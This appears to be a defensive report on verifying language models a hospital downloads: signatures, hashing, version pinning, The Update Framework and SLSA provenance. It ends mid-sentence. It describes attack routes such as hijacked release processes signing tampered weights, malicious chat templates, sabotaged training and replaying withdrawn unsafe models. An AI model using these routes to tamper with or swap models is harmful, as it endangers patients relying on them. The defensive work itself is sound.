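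IBM's *Signature verification* shows one way to publish this information. On its own website, IBM gives the email address used to sign its Granite models and the login service that verifies the address. An attacker who took over IBM's page on a model hub could replace the model and the signature there, but not the details on IBM's website.

NVIDIA's arrangement is weaker in this respect. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies its models. Someone who controlled NGC could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A hospital can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once and using that copy to check later updates. The hospital then depends only on the first download being genuine.

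A lookalike publisher can still pass a signature check. A fake publisher can sign its models correctly under its own name, and staff who mistake it for the real one will enter the fake identity as the expected one.

### Bare keys, certificates and keyless signing

The OpenSSF format works with several kinds of key. The publisher chooses one, and the hospital has to check signatures accordingly.

| Method | What the hospital needs beforehand | Main weakness |
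| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | A thief who has the private key can sign until every user stops accepting it |
| Self-signed certificate | The certificate itself | The same, and many organisations' security policies discourage it |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's certificate and the publisher's name | A stolen key still works, and the authority could certify the wrong person |
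| Sigstore's keyless signing | The publisher's identity and login service | Anyone who takes over the publisher's account or release process can sign |

A bare key is a pair of numbers with no name attached. A hospital with one or two suppliers could manage bare keys easily, but it has to find out for itself whose key each one is and when to stop trusting it. A certificate attaches a name to the key. In a self-signed certificate, the publisher vouches for its own name, so the hospital gains little over a bare key. In a certificate issued by a certificate authority, the authority has confirmed the name.

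In the example that Maruseac and colleagues give, the user supplies the certificate authority's certificate but no publisher's name. If the authority has many customers, a signature from any of them could apparently pass this check, so the hospital would have to check the name separately. The problem doesn't arise with a private authority that certifies only one company's signing keys.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes keyless signing, which uses a new key that nobody has to keep afterward. The publisher logs in through a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties this identity to the key and remains valid just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them. The publisher distributes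 proof of the log entry with the model. Users can check the signature long after the certificate has expired, because the log's timestamp shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

An automated process can also sign this way. Its identity is the address of a particular release process in a code repository. A hospital that expects this address will reject a model that one of the publisher's employees signed from a personal account.

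The log makes it hard to misuse an identity in secret. If an employee or a thief signs a fake model in the publisher's name, the signature passes verification only if it has a log entry, which the publisher can see. Someone has to check the log to notice the entry, so Sigstore advises publishers to monitor it for their own identity. In October 2025 it was still developing a tool for this. Even a publisher that monitors the log learns of a false signature only after it has been made, and by then a hospital with automatic updates may already have installed the model.

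On an OpenSSF podcast in July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the format, recommended keyless signing because publishers no longer have to protect keys or deal with leaked ones. The group supports the older methods because many organisations don't use Sigstore yet. For a hospital, keyless signing has a drawback that bare keys lack, because it identifies the publisher by a name that someone else can later acquire. If a publisher closes and lets its internet domain expire, the domain's next owner could probably sign with the old email address, much as strangers can register abandoned names on Hugging Face.

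### The cost of hashing a large model

Hashing is the slowest part of signing and checking a model, and it takes longer for larger models. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) hashed GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.6 billion parameters that occupied 8.6 GB in their tests. This took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function.

At that rate, a 400 GB model would take about 20 minutes. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the slowest function, and the OpenSSF program can split large files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel. Even 20 minutes hardly matters for a monthly update, but it matters more if the hospital checks the model every time it loads, for example when a server restarts while clinicians are waiting.

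Frequent signature checks are useful because someone inside the network can alter a file after the hospital has approved it. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model before every use, including when a user selects it for an application. Maruseac described a less demanding alternative, in which the user checks the model once after downloading it and then moves it to storage that nobody can modify. This works as long as the storage truly can't be modified.

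Gan and Ghodsi of Purdue University built Sentry to make checks fast enough to run often. It hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) after they load into its memory. Each step of an ordinary hash function depends on the result of the one before, so a GPU's parallel cores are of little use. Sentry instead cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks at the same time. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one digest is left. This structure is a Merkle tree. For four blocks with the digests h₁ to h₄, the final digest is H(H(h₁‖h₂)‖H(h₃‖h₄)), where ‖ means joining two digests end to end.

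In most tests, the fastest version of Sentry hashed the weights in place in GPU memory. It was 11 to 269 times as fast as Sigstore's method on a CPU, with the largest speedup on GPT2-XL using the hash function SHA3. Speedups were smaller with SHA-256, the default in the OpenSSF program, ranging from 1.1 to 30 times across all versions of Sentry on the same GPU, because modern CPUs have dedicated circuits for SHA-256 that already make Sigstore's method fast. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the speedup with SHA-256 reached 52 times on GPT2-XL.

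The fastest version also needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL. Another version first copied all the weights into one continuous block and needed 8.6 GB extra, which would be impractical for a hospital whose model nearly fills its GPUs.

Sentry has not been tested at the scale hospitals need. The largest model in the experiments was GPT2-XL, and DeepSeek-R1, which Bonn runs in quantised form, has about 400 times as many parameters. Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs. It covers only the weights, so the tokenizer and chat template need a separate check. Because a Merkle tree produces a different digest from ordinary SHA-256, a hospital couldn't compare Sentry's result with the file digests in an OpenSSF manifest. The publisher would have to sign the model with Sentry as well, or the hospital could do so itself after its first check.

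### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the catalogue marks signed models with a badge. The signed models include a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA released that copy, so a hospital that uses it relies on NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype in which publishers upload a model as usual and the site signs it under the uploader's account, then checks the signature and displays the result. By July 2026, according to Maruseac, Kaggle's upload software created the signatures and its servers checked them. Publishers have almost nothing extra to do, which should help adoption. But anyone who took over a publisher's Kaggle account would presumably get a valid signature just as easily.

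On Hugging Face, a publisher can add a signature file to a model's repository like any other file. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. In 2025, Sigstore named Hugging Face as a hub that could integrate Sigstore's software. Hugging Face does not appear to check signatures itself yet, so users have to install the software and run it.

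Few users are likely to check a signature if the software that loads the model doesn't do it for them. In the code they examined, Nguyen and colleagues found no common pattern of checking where a model came from. Maruseac would like PyTorch and JAX, a similar framework, to verify a model before loading it and stop if the signature fails. In July 2026 this was still a hope. He also suggested adding the check to Ollama, a popular program for downloading and running models on one's own computer.

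Automatic checks of this kind would protect people who never think about signatures, but the frameworks would still have to check that each signature came from the expected publisher. If they accepted any valid signature, the signed fake would pass. A hospital can specify the expected publisher itself when it sets up its update process. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates models in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers.

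The hospital also needs a genuine copy of the checking program, because a fake one could approve any file. NVIDIA recommends comparing the program's digest with the expected one when installing it.

### When the publisher's own release process is compromised

On 11 May 2026, attackers released 84 validly signed malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a publisher of open-source software libraries. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, a project that sets security standards for building software, reconstructs the attack. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. A misconfigured automatic process ran the proposed code with TanStack's own permissions, and this code planted malicious files in a store of reusable components. TanStack's genuine release process later loaded those files, which took the process's temporary login token from memory and used it to publish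 the malicious packages.

Each package came with an attestation (a signed statement about how it was built) made through Sigstore's keyless signing. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, because the malicious code had run inside that process. A user who compared the signer with the expected identity would have found nothing wrong.

TanStack's packages are ordinary software, but a model publisher can sign through the same kind of automated process. If attackers took over that process and altered the weights before signing, the model would pass all four steps of the check. Obtaining the expected identity from a separate source would not protect the hospital, because that identity would be correct.

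SLSA argues that stricter separation between automated processes would have stopped this attack. According to several reports, the packages met the project's Build Level 3, which requires such separation, but the system that built them reached only Level 2. TanStack could also have noticed the attack sooner. Both release runs that published malicious packages failed, and an alert for packages published from a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes.

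The attack spread to Mistral, which Nagaraja and Bahsi use as their example of a model supplier. According to Mistral (2026), the attackers published malicious versions of the packages that programmers use to connect to its models. One of these, a Python package, collected passwords and other credentials from Linux computers and stayed online for about three hours. Mistral traced the problem to a developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. It did not report any change to its model weights.

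Checking the release process would have caught the fake Python package. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, notes that the fake version had no matching code or release run in Mistral's repository and had bypassed the company's normal release process. Such an identity check could not have stopped other fakes from the same campaign.

Signing keys were also at risk. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware affected two employees' devices and reached code repositories containing the certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, and replaced them as a precaution. It waited until 12 June, a month after the attack, to fully revoke the old certificate, because revoking it immediately could have stopped Mac users from installing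 or first opening genuine apps. Until then, it relied on a second check built into macOS to block fakes. If someone signed a model with a stolen bare key, there would be no second check unless the hospital had added one.

OpenAI was also introducing a rule that makes its systems wait before they install newly released packages. Hospitals could do the same with models, since a new version is seldom urgent. A week's delay would have avoided the malicious Mistral packages. It would help less against altered weights that only give wrong answers, because those might go unnoticed for much longer.

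Weights can also be wrong before anyone signs them. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. A signature added after such sabotage would be valid, and checking it would reveal only later changes. Google's assurance about signed models therefore depends on the training system being trustworthy. A signature would also be valid if a publisher accepted a malicious change proposed by a hijacked conversion service, as in HiddenLayer's demonstration, and then signed the result. A signed old release with a known fault passes the check too.

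## Forged version information and replayed old versions

Old signatures stay valid, so a hospital that checks every signature can still install last year's release, thinking it is this month's update. To avoid this, the hospital has to know which version is current, and it usually gets that information from the same hub or mirror that supplies the files. An attacker who controls that information can choose which version the hospital installs without altering any model file, which is probably why Nagaraja and Bahsi's definition mentions "versioning requests".

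### From a name to a set of files

A request for a model on Hugging Face goes through five steps.

1. The client gives the model's name, such as lysandre/arxiv-nlp.
2. It can add a version label. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, this can be a branch (a line of development such as "main"), a tag (a name for one saved state, such as "v1.0") or a commit identifier.
3. The hub looks up the commit that the label currently points to.
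4. The commit determines the list of files.
5. The client downloads the files.

A client that requests a file without naming a version gets the newest commit on "main". Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* gives an example in which a client requests a configuration file this way. The file is saved in a local folder named with the commit's 40-character identifier, which begins with 894a9ad. Because the hub chose the commit, the folder name may be the client's only record of which version it received.

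Suppose a hospital's update script requests the version of a model labelled "main" on 1 March and again on 1 April. If the publisher adds a commit to "main" between those dates, the hospital receives different files in April, even though the script, model name and label haven't changed. A label that can point to different files over time is a floating reference. It works the same way whether the new commit is an improvement or a malicious change, like the altered chat templates that an attacker added to two models on Hugging Face in November.

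Anyone with enough access to a Git repository can delete a tag such as "v1.0" and create it again on another commit, so a tag, like "main", can later point to different files. A commit identifier is safer because Git computes it from the saved content and its history, but it only specifies which files the hub should send. Hugging Face delivers large files through a content delivery network, a system of servers around the world that keep copies, and the hospital can confirm what has arrived only by computing the digests itself.

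### Default versions and labels that move

Ollama also has floating references, because it lets users leave out most of a model's name and fills in the rest. With the defaults listed in documentation hosted by Mintlify, a request for "llama3" becomes a request for registry.ollama.ai/library/llama3:latest. The last part, "latest", is the tag, which Ollama's *API* describes as identifying a specific version. But a tag usually gives the model's size or quantisation, as in "llama3:8b", so even a user who specifies one may not have chosen a particular release.

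An Ollama user can also give a local model any name. Some programming tools request Anthropic's claude-3-5-sonnet by name, and Ollama suggests copying another model to that name so that the tools work. This is harmless when the user does it on purpose. But when a program requests a model by name, getting a response doesn't show which model produced it.

Organisations that manage many models often keep them in a registry, a catalogue of their models and versions. MLflow, an open-source registry, numbers each model's versions from 1 upwards and lets users attach an alias to any of them. For example, the alias "champion" can point to version 1 today and version 2 next week. MLflow developer Jasapara added a rule that bans "latest" and version numbers such as "v7" as aliases. Without the rule, someone could attach "v7" to version 5, and any program requesting "v7" would receive the older model.

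Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* describes a similar registry, in which one version of every model must have the alias "default". A request that names no version gets that one, so anyone with permission to move the alias can change which version all such requests get.

### Servers that load new versions by themselves

Once a model reaches the hospital's own storage, the software that runs it has to select a version again. TensorFlow Serving, a program that loads models and uses them to answer requests, runs the version with the highest number unless the administrator configures it otherwise. It regularly checks the storage folder for new versions.

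The version number is the name of a subfolder. If version 42 is running, anyone who can write to the storage can add a folder called 43, and the server will switch to its contents regardless of where the folder came from. Deleting the newest folder should return the server to an older version, though Nagaraja and Bahsi's analysis does not examine this.

NVIDIA's Triton, another program for running models, has a more cautious default. NVIDIA's *Model Management* describes three modes. In the default mode, NONE, Triton loads the models at startup and ignores later changes to the folder. In POLL mode, it repeatedly checks for changes and loads them automatically. In EXPLICIT mode, it loads a model only when an administrator or another program requests it.

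NVIDIA advises against POLL mode in production because Triton might read a folder while someone is still copying files into it. Turning polling off also removes an easy route for an attacker. Older installations may poll by default, as version 1.13 did according to NVIDIA's documentation for that release. The current default mostly delays a fake version rather than blocking it, because a folder that an attacker adds will load at the next restart.

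| Software | Version used if nobody specifies one | What changes the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Newest commit on "main" | A new commit |
| Ollama | The tag "latest" | New files under the same tag |
| Google Cloud's registry | The version with the alias "default" | Moving the alias |
| TensorFlow Serving | Highest version number | A new folder with a higher number |
| NVIDIA Triton | Highest version number | A new folder with a higher number, after a restart in the default mode |

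The entry for Triton's default version comes from NVIDIA's *Model Configuration*, a guide to an earlier release. The table omits MLflow because its standard model address already contains a version number or an alias.

These defaults are convenient, and most users probably want the newest version. But the defaults also mean that a hospital's model can change without anyone deciding to change it.

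### What version names reveal on Hugging Face

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's name and description often give a careful administrator little help in noticing such a change. The researchers collected 52,227 language models and examined the names of 384 by hand. In this sample alone, they found 148 ways of composing a name from elements such as the base model, size, task and version.

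They then searched all the names for version labels such as "v2" or "v1.1". Only 3,471 names (6.64%) had one. This is somewhat of an undercount, because the search required a "v" before the number and would have missed a name such as ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1. Still, most publishers evidently don't put a version in the name, and Hugging Face doesn't require them to.

Model files change much more often than names do. The repositories had recorded 1,282,874 file changes, of which 524,419 (40.87%) affected weight files. About a third of the models had at least one such change. The paper's results show that the 40.87% is the weights' share of all file changes, but its abstract presents it as the share of weight changes that names and documentation fail to mention. The number of changes overstates the number of new versions, since a new release of a model whose weights are split into ten files would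 probably count as ten changes.

A version number, where one exists, is a poor guide to what has changed. In ordinary software, a step from version 1 to version 2 usually means that something may stop working, while a step from 1.0 to 1.1 means a smaller change. Ajibode and colleagues counted an average of 31 changes in major versions and 10 in minor ones. But when they sorted the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between major and minor versions. A hospital therefore can't safely assume that a minor version update will change a model's answers only slightly.

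Many publishers also put each new version in a new repository with a new name, so a client that keeps requesting the old name will never receive the new model. Somebody at the hospital has to notice the release and enter the new name by hand, and may pick a lookalike repository by mistake.

A model's configuration file does not always give the model's version. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration file of a chatbot called rockchatbot. The file names Microsoft's DialoGPT-small, the model rockchatbot's developer started from. It has no entry for rockchatbot's own version, and the only version number in it, 4.2.2, belongs to the Transformers library.

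The 2026 study covered 317,133 models. The publishers of more than half of them had left out the licence or how they had derived the model from an earlier one. The researchers trained software to fill such gaps using the setting names in each model's configuration file and the tags on its page. It identified the type of model correctly in 97.7% of cases and the task in 91.3%. With the gaps filled, the researchers could trace 131,788 chains from one model to the next, up from 31,795.

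The method is useful for an inventory, but it doesn't recover version numbers and offers little protection against forgers. It uses neither the weights nor the values of the settings, so a forged model with a genuine model's configuration and tags would get the same result as the genuine one.

### Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks

Linux distributions faced the same problem long before model hubs did. They deliver software through package managers, programs that find, download and install updates, and volunteers run many of the mirrors that supply the files. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) examined ten popular package managers and found vulnerabilities in all of them. The researchers also used false credentials to apply to run official mirrors for five distributions, and all five accepted their applications. The researchers estimated that an attacker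 with one mirror could take over or crash hundreds to thousands of computers a week.

The attacker they imagined could answer a client's requests and had old files with genuine signatures, but had no signing key. Someone attacking a hospital would be in the same position after taking over a mirror or intercepting the hospital's traffic. Such an attacker can't forge a file that passes the signature check, but can choose which genuine files the client receives.

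In a rollback attack, which Cappos and colleagues call a replay attack, the attacker serves an old release as if it were current. The signature check succeeds because the publisher did sign that release. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* explains that the client can verify the signature on the list of packages but can't tell that the list is old. Most of the package managers studied refused to replace an installed program with an older version, so the attack worked mainly on programs the user was installing for the first time. A hospital would be similarly exposed when setting up a new server with no record of the previous version.

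In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps a client on its current version by repeating an answer that used to be correct, so the client concludes that there is nothing to install. The Shostack + Friends Blog gives the example of an attacker who stores a publisher's genuine message that version 3.1 is the latest and sends it again after version 3.2 has come out. Cappos and colleagues found that none of the ten package managers could resist this attack. It would be hard to notice with language models, because their publishers release new versions at irregular intervals and a few months without an update wouldn't seem strange.

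A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files that never belonged together. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) calls it a metadata inconsistency attack. Portage, one of the package managers in the 2008 study, had a separate signed description for every version of every package. An attacker could therefore offer any combination of old and new packages, and each would pass its own check.

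The signed manifest prevents this within a single model, but not between a model and other parts that are signed separately. If a hospital uses a base model from one publisher and an adapter from another, an attacker could pair this year's base model with an adapter made for last year's. Both signatures would be valid, but nobody would have tested the combination.

The attackers in the 2008 study wanted old software because it had known security holes. An attacker could also want an old model because it gives harmful answers. If a publisher withdraws a release for giving dangerous advice about a drug, for example, an attacker who brings it back gets a harmful model without training one or altering any weights. Known attacks on model hubs have used simpler methods, so this remains a possibility rather than something hospitals have experienced.

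### The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues argue that an update system has to verify that an update's content is authentic, that the update is current, and that its files belong together. A signature on the files verifies only the content. They designed The Update Framework (TUF) to verify all three, drawing partly on the 2008 work. TUF is a specification that programmers can implement in an existing update system, and it works for any kind of file.

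TUF divides the publisher's authority among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs a small file of metadata (information about other files). The table also shows what Samuel and colleagues say a thief could do with each role's keys if the thief could also answer the client's requests.

| Role | What its signed file contains | What a thief could do with its keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The keys that clients should trust for every role | Anything, including installing malicious files |
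| Targets | The available files, with their sizes and digests | Nothing without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The current number of every targets file | Nothing alone, but mix-and-match attacks with the timestamp keys |
| Timestamp | The number and usually the digest of the current snapshot file | A freeze attack, until another role's file expires |

The 2010 paper calls the snapshot role the release role, but the task is the same. A role can have several keys and require signatures from a minimum number of them. If the root role needs three signatures out of five, a thief with only two of the keys cannot act as the root role.

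Each metadata file has an expiry date and a version number that increases with every new edition. The publisher renews the timestamp file often, usually with an automated computer. That computer has to be online, which makes its key easier to steal, so TUF gives the key as little power as possible. The specification forbids automated keys for any role that clients ultimately rely on for the files they install. This is stricter than keyless signing of models by an automated release process, the kind of process that attackers took over at TanStack.

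The client starts with a copy of the root file that came with its software. It first looks for newer root files, each of which must have enough signatures from both the old and the new keys. It then downloads the timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot file. The snapshot file identifies the current targets file, which gives the model's size and digest. At each step, the client checks the signatures, version number and expiry date before it continues. It passes the model on for installation only after the model's digest matches.

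Suppose a client has already accepted a timestamp file with version number v, and at time t it receives another with version number v′ and expiry date e. It accepts the new file only if the signatures are valid, v′ > v and e > t. If v′ < v, it reports a possible rollback attack, and if the file has expired, it reports a possible freeze attack.

### A worked example

Suppose a publisher signs a new timestamp file every day, and each file expires after seven days. A hospital checks for updates on the first of each month. On 1 March it accepts timestamp number 212 and installs release 7 of its model. The publisher publishes release 8 on 20 March. On 1 April an attacker controls the hospital's connection and has kept copies of the publisher's old files.

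| Timestamp file the hospital receives on 1 April | Expiry date | Release it leads to | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number 148, signed on 27 December | 3 January | 5 | Rejected, because 148 is lower than 212 |
| Number 215, signed on 4 March | 11 March | 7 | Rejected, because it has expired |
| Number 243, signed on 1 April | 8 April | 8 | Accepted |

The attacker first tries to take the hospital back to release 5. The signature on file number 148 is genuine, but the client has already recorded number 212, so it discards the file, ends the update and reports a possible rollback.

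The attacker then tries to hide release 8 by sending the file numbered 215. This file is newer than any the client has accepted, so the client can't detect the attack by comparing numbers, but it can by checking the expiry date. The client still can't install release 8 while the attacker controls the connection, but it no longer treats release 7 as current, and the hospital can look for another way to get the update.

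The version number check and the expiry date check are both necessary. A new server has no earlier version number to compare against, so it depends on the expiry date alone. A client that checked only the date could accept an older file that hadn't expired yet.

The attacker can also send number 212 again. Under the specification's steps, a timestamp with an unchanged number ends the update without an error, because it normally means nothing is new. The specification also forbids clients from trusting an expired file, so an implementation has to check the expiry date on the copy it already holds. Otherwise, this simple freeze attack could go unreported.

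An attacker can still cause some delay even when every check works. If release 8 had come out on 30 March, the attacker could have shown the hospital a timestamp from 29 March, which would still have been valid on 1 April. The hospital would then not have learned of the release until its next check in May. Checking every day would protect it better, even if it installed new models only once a month.

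### What The Update Framework depends on

The checks protect a client only if its programmers implemented them correctly. Vulners, a database of software vulnerabilities, lists a fault in go-tuf, an implementation of TUF in the programming language Go. Before version 0.3.0, its rollback checks didn't work properly, so an attacker could make clients install older software than they had already seen. Vulners rates the fault's severity at 8.8 out of 10. A hospital that relied on such a client could have accepted the wrong release even with the right signed files from the publisher.

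Expiry dates also depend on the client's clock. If an attacker sets the clock back to 5 March, number 215 becomes valid again. The specification mentions wrong clocks as an open question because many users have them. A hospital that keeps its model servers on an isolated network, as Bonn does, needs a trusted time source inside that network and must bring in fresh timestamp files along with the models.

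In a fast-forward attack, a term from The Update Framework, an attacker with the right stolen keys signs metadata with an extremely high version number. Once the client has accepted it, the client treats every genuine update as a rollback. To recover, the publisher replaces the stolen timestamp or snapshot keys through a new root file, and the client then deletes the version numbers it had stored for the timestamp and snapshot roles.

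The size of TUF's snapshot file could be an obstacle for a large hub. Samuel and colleagues tested TUF with the Python package index, which then held more than 8,000 libraries, and gave each library its own targets file. The snapshot file was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB after compression. At the same rate, a snapshot covering the 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face would be about 600 MB before compression. The current specification lets publishers shrink the file by leaving out some details. A publisher that used TUF only for its own models would not have this problem, because its snapshot would have a few dozen entries at most.

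### What a model signature says about the version

The OpenSSF signature doesn't show that a model is current. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format in June 2025, it had a place for additional fields but didn't yet support them. The group was working on adding more information, including the model's version. Their introduction mentions no expiry date.

An attacker could therefore copy release 5 and its genuine signature into a folder labelled release 8. All four steps of the signature check would apparently succeed.

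A publisher could reduce this risk today by adding a small text file with the model's name and version to the folder before signing. The manifest would then include the file's digest, so changing the version would invalidate the signature. Someone would have to program the hospital's update software to read this file and compare it with the version it had requested. This check would expose an old release with a new label, but it wouldn't reveal a freeze, because the current version's file would still be correct.

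With keyless signing, Sigstore's public log records when the publisher signed each model, so a hospital could refuse any release signed earlier than the one it is running. To detect a freeze, the hospital would still need a recent signed statement of which version is current, like TUF's timestamp file. The major model hubs don't appear to offer one yet.

### Pinning and going back on purpose

Until they do, a hospital's simplest defence is pinning, which Unit 42 recommends as protection against reused publisher names. Pinning works just as well against moved labels and rollback attacks, because the client requests one exact commit or digest and never looks up the latest version. If someone has broken into the hub, a digest protects better than a commit identifier because the client can check the files it receives against the digest.

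Pinning keeps the version the hospital chose, including any faults in it. Someone who had pinned the first version of the malicious models from November would have kept the malware attached to the weights.

The greater drawback of pinning is that the hospital doesn't receive fixes automatically. If the publisher corrects a chat template, replaces a faulty tokenizer or withdraws a model that gives unsafe advice, the hospital will keep using the version it pinned. If nobody looks for new releases, the hospital will be stuck on an outdated version, just as it would be after a freeze attack. Someone therefore needs to check the publisher's announcements regularly, preferably through a channel other than the hub, and decide whether to move to the next version. This drawback seems acceptable for a hospital, because it can't rely on earlier tests of a model that changes without warning.

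Sometimes the hospital also has to return to an older version, because a new release can pass its tests and still handle some group of patients badly. TensorFlow recommends pinning for this case too. The administrator specifies version 42 by number, and the server stops using version 43. If the hospital's applications request the label "stable", the administrator can move the label back to 42 without changing the applications. Going back is quick only if version 42 is still in storage. A hospital that deleted it to save space would have to download it again during the incident, and the publisher may have removed it.

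A strict rule against older versions would block this kind of recovery along with the attack. TUF avoids the conflict because its version numbers belong to the metadata files, not the models. If release 8 in the example proved faulty, the publisher could sign a new targets file that listed the files of release 7 again, followed by new snapshot and timestamp files. The client would accept the older model because the version numbers of all three metadata files would have gone up, and an attacker without the keys couldn't sign those files.

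When the hospital itself decides to go back to an earlier version, it has no such signature from the publisher. Its update software needs an exception to the usual rule, and an attacker could try to misuse that exception. A safe exception would permit only one digest, recorded when the hospital first approved that version, and would require approval from someone other than the requester.

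## Provenance records and the decision to admit a new version

A hospital that has checked a release's signature and confirmed that the release is current still doesn't know how the publisher made it. A model's answers depend on its base model, its training data and any later conversion, and nobody can determine these from the weights. The publisher can supply this history as provenance, a record of where an artefact came from and what people did to it. The hospital can use that record at an admission gate, an automated check that a new version must pass before deployment.

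### How a record is tied to a file

Provenance usually comes as an attestation, a signed statement about an artefact. The OpenSSF model signature uses the in-toto format for its statement, and build records can use it too. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. The first identifies the statement's format, and the second lists the artefacts it covers, each with a digest. The third gives the type of claim, such as a build record or a malware scan, and the fourth contains the claim itself.

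Software matches a provenance record to a file by digest alone, and the file's name is optional. A genuine model's record therefore doesn't apply to altered weights, whatever the attacker names them.

A statement can list digests from several hash functions for the same file, and one match is enough to identify the file. This is risky if the list includes an obsolete function such as MD5, because attackers can make a harmless file and a malicious one with the same MD5 digest. They could then obtain a record for the harmless file and deliver the malicious one. The format leaves the choice of functions to the publisher and the user, so a hospital should count only matches under a strong function such as SHA-256.

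The claim in a build record usually follows a template from SLSA. The example below applies it to an invented model that a company has fine-tuned to summarise discharge letters. The digests are shortened, and a real record would list every file in the release.

| Part of the record | Entry | What the hospital does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | weights.safetensors, 4fd1 | Compares the digest with the downloaded file's |
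| Build type | Fine-tuning run | Looks up how to read the other entries |
| External parameters | Training code from "main", three passes over the data | Compares them with what it expects |
| Dependencies | Base model 9a07, letters dataset c3e2, code commit 71bd | Checks the base model against a signed release it knows |
| Builder | The company's training platform | Accepts this platform only with its own signer |
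| Start and finish | 3 November, 08:10 to 19:42 | Keeps them for a later investigation |

External parameters are the settings that a person starting the build can choose. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so the hospital has to check them. The platform can also record its own settings, which need no check because the hospital already trusts the platform. In GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification*, these settings are the name, type and processor architecture of the machine that ran the job, and the job's number.

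Even at its highest level, SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies completely, so the company may have trained on a dataset that isn't listed. The record also contains nothing about whether the summaries are accurate, so test results need a separate attestation.

### False records

Anyone can write a false record. An attacker who has replaced the weights in the example could enter the digest of the forged weights as the subject and leave every other line unchanged. SLSA's *Build* sets out levels that differ mainly in how hard it is to forge a record.

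| Level | Requirement | Difficulty of forging the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | There is no record to forge |
| 1 | A record of how the artefact was built, possibly unsigned | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and from the signing key | Beyond most attackers |

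A Level 1 record is still useful against honest mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the code. To guard against an attacker, a hospital needs at least Level 2 and a list of which signers may sign for each build platform. In SLSA's example, Google can sign for Google Cloud Build but GitHub cannot.

Even a Level 3 platform records only what it can observe. It can compute the digest of the letters dataset, but it can't verify that the letters are real or that nobody has planted false dosages in them. A level also applies to one artefact and not to its dependencies, so a company could use a Level 3 platform to fine-tune a base model that has no provenance record. SLSA also doesn't cover publishers that deliberately produce malicious software, which is a large exclusion for models from an unfamiliar publisher.

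### True records of malicious builds

A provenance record can also accurately describe a malicious build, as it did when attackers released packages through TanStack's own release process. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published all the malicious versions within six minutes.

The isolation that SLSA requires at Level 3 would have prevented this. On GitHub, however, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared build process instead of writing their own, so users must trust whoever controls the shared process. The platform also doesn't check whether the code is malicious, so if an attacker persuades a publisher to accept a malicious change, the platform will build it as written and record the build.

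In version 1.2, SLSA added a second set of levels for source code, with records of who changed the code and whether anyone reviewed it. A hospital could require both build and source records, so an attacker would also have to get past the review. As another defence, a second party can independently rebuild the same source on its own machines. If the two results should be identical but aren't, something went wrong in one of the builds.

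Rebuilding suits ordinary software better than language models. Hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training of a large model, and a repeated run would rarely produce exactly the same weights. Repeating shorter steps, such as quantisation, is more realistic.

### Lists of ingredients

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software that went into a system. SLSA compares the equivalent list for ordinary software to the ingredients label on food, and its own guidelines to the hygiene rules that make the label credible. A publisher that types the list by hand can omit a component or enter the wrong version.

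On the OpenSSF podcast, Mihai Maruseac described a system in which a program called GUAC would collect the signed provenance records of every model and dataset. If someone marked a dataset as unusable, GUAC would find all the models trained on it. If a publisher withdrew a base model, a hospital could use the same search to find which of its fine-tuned models were built from that model. Maruseac presented this as an ideal for a few years from now, and it would work only if publishers along the whole chain had attached records.

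### The Glasgow promotion gate

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos of the University of Glasgow propose an admission gate that uses these records. They call it a promotion gate because it controls the promotion of artefacts into a trusted environment, which could be a training system or a deployed one.

The gate receives two sets of claims. Training claims cover the training run's data, code, software environment, main settings, hardware and logs, and a signature ties them to the model's digest. Release claims cover how to use the model safely: its identity and file format, whether it contains code, summaries of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. They come as a bill of materials in CycloneDX, a standard inventory format.

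The gate then applies its checks:

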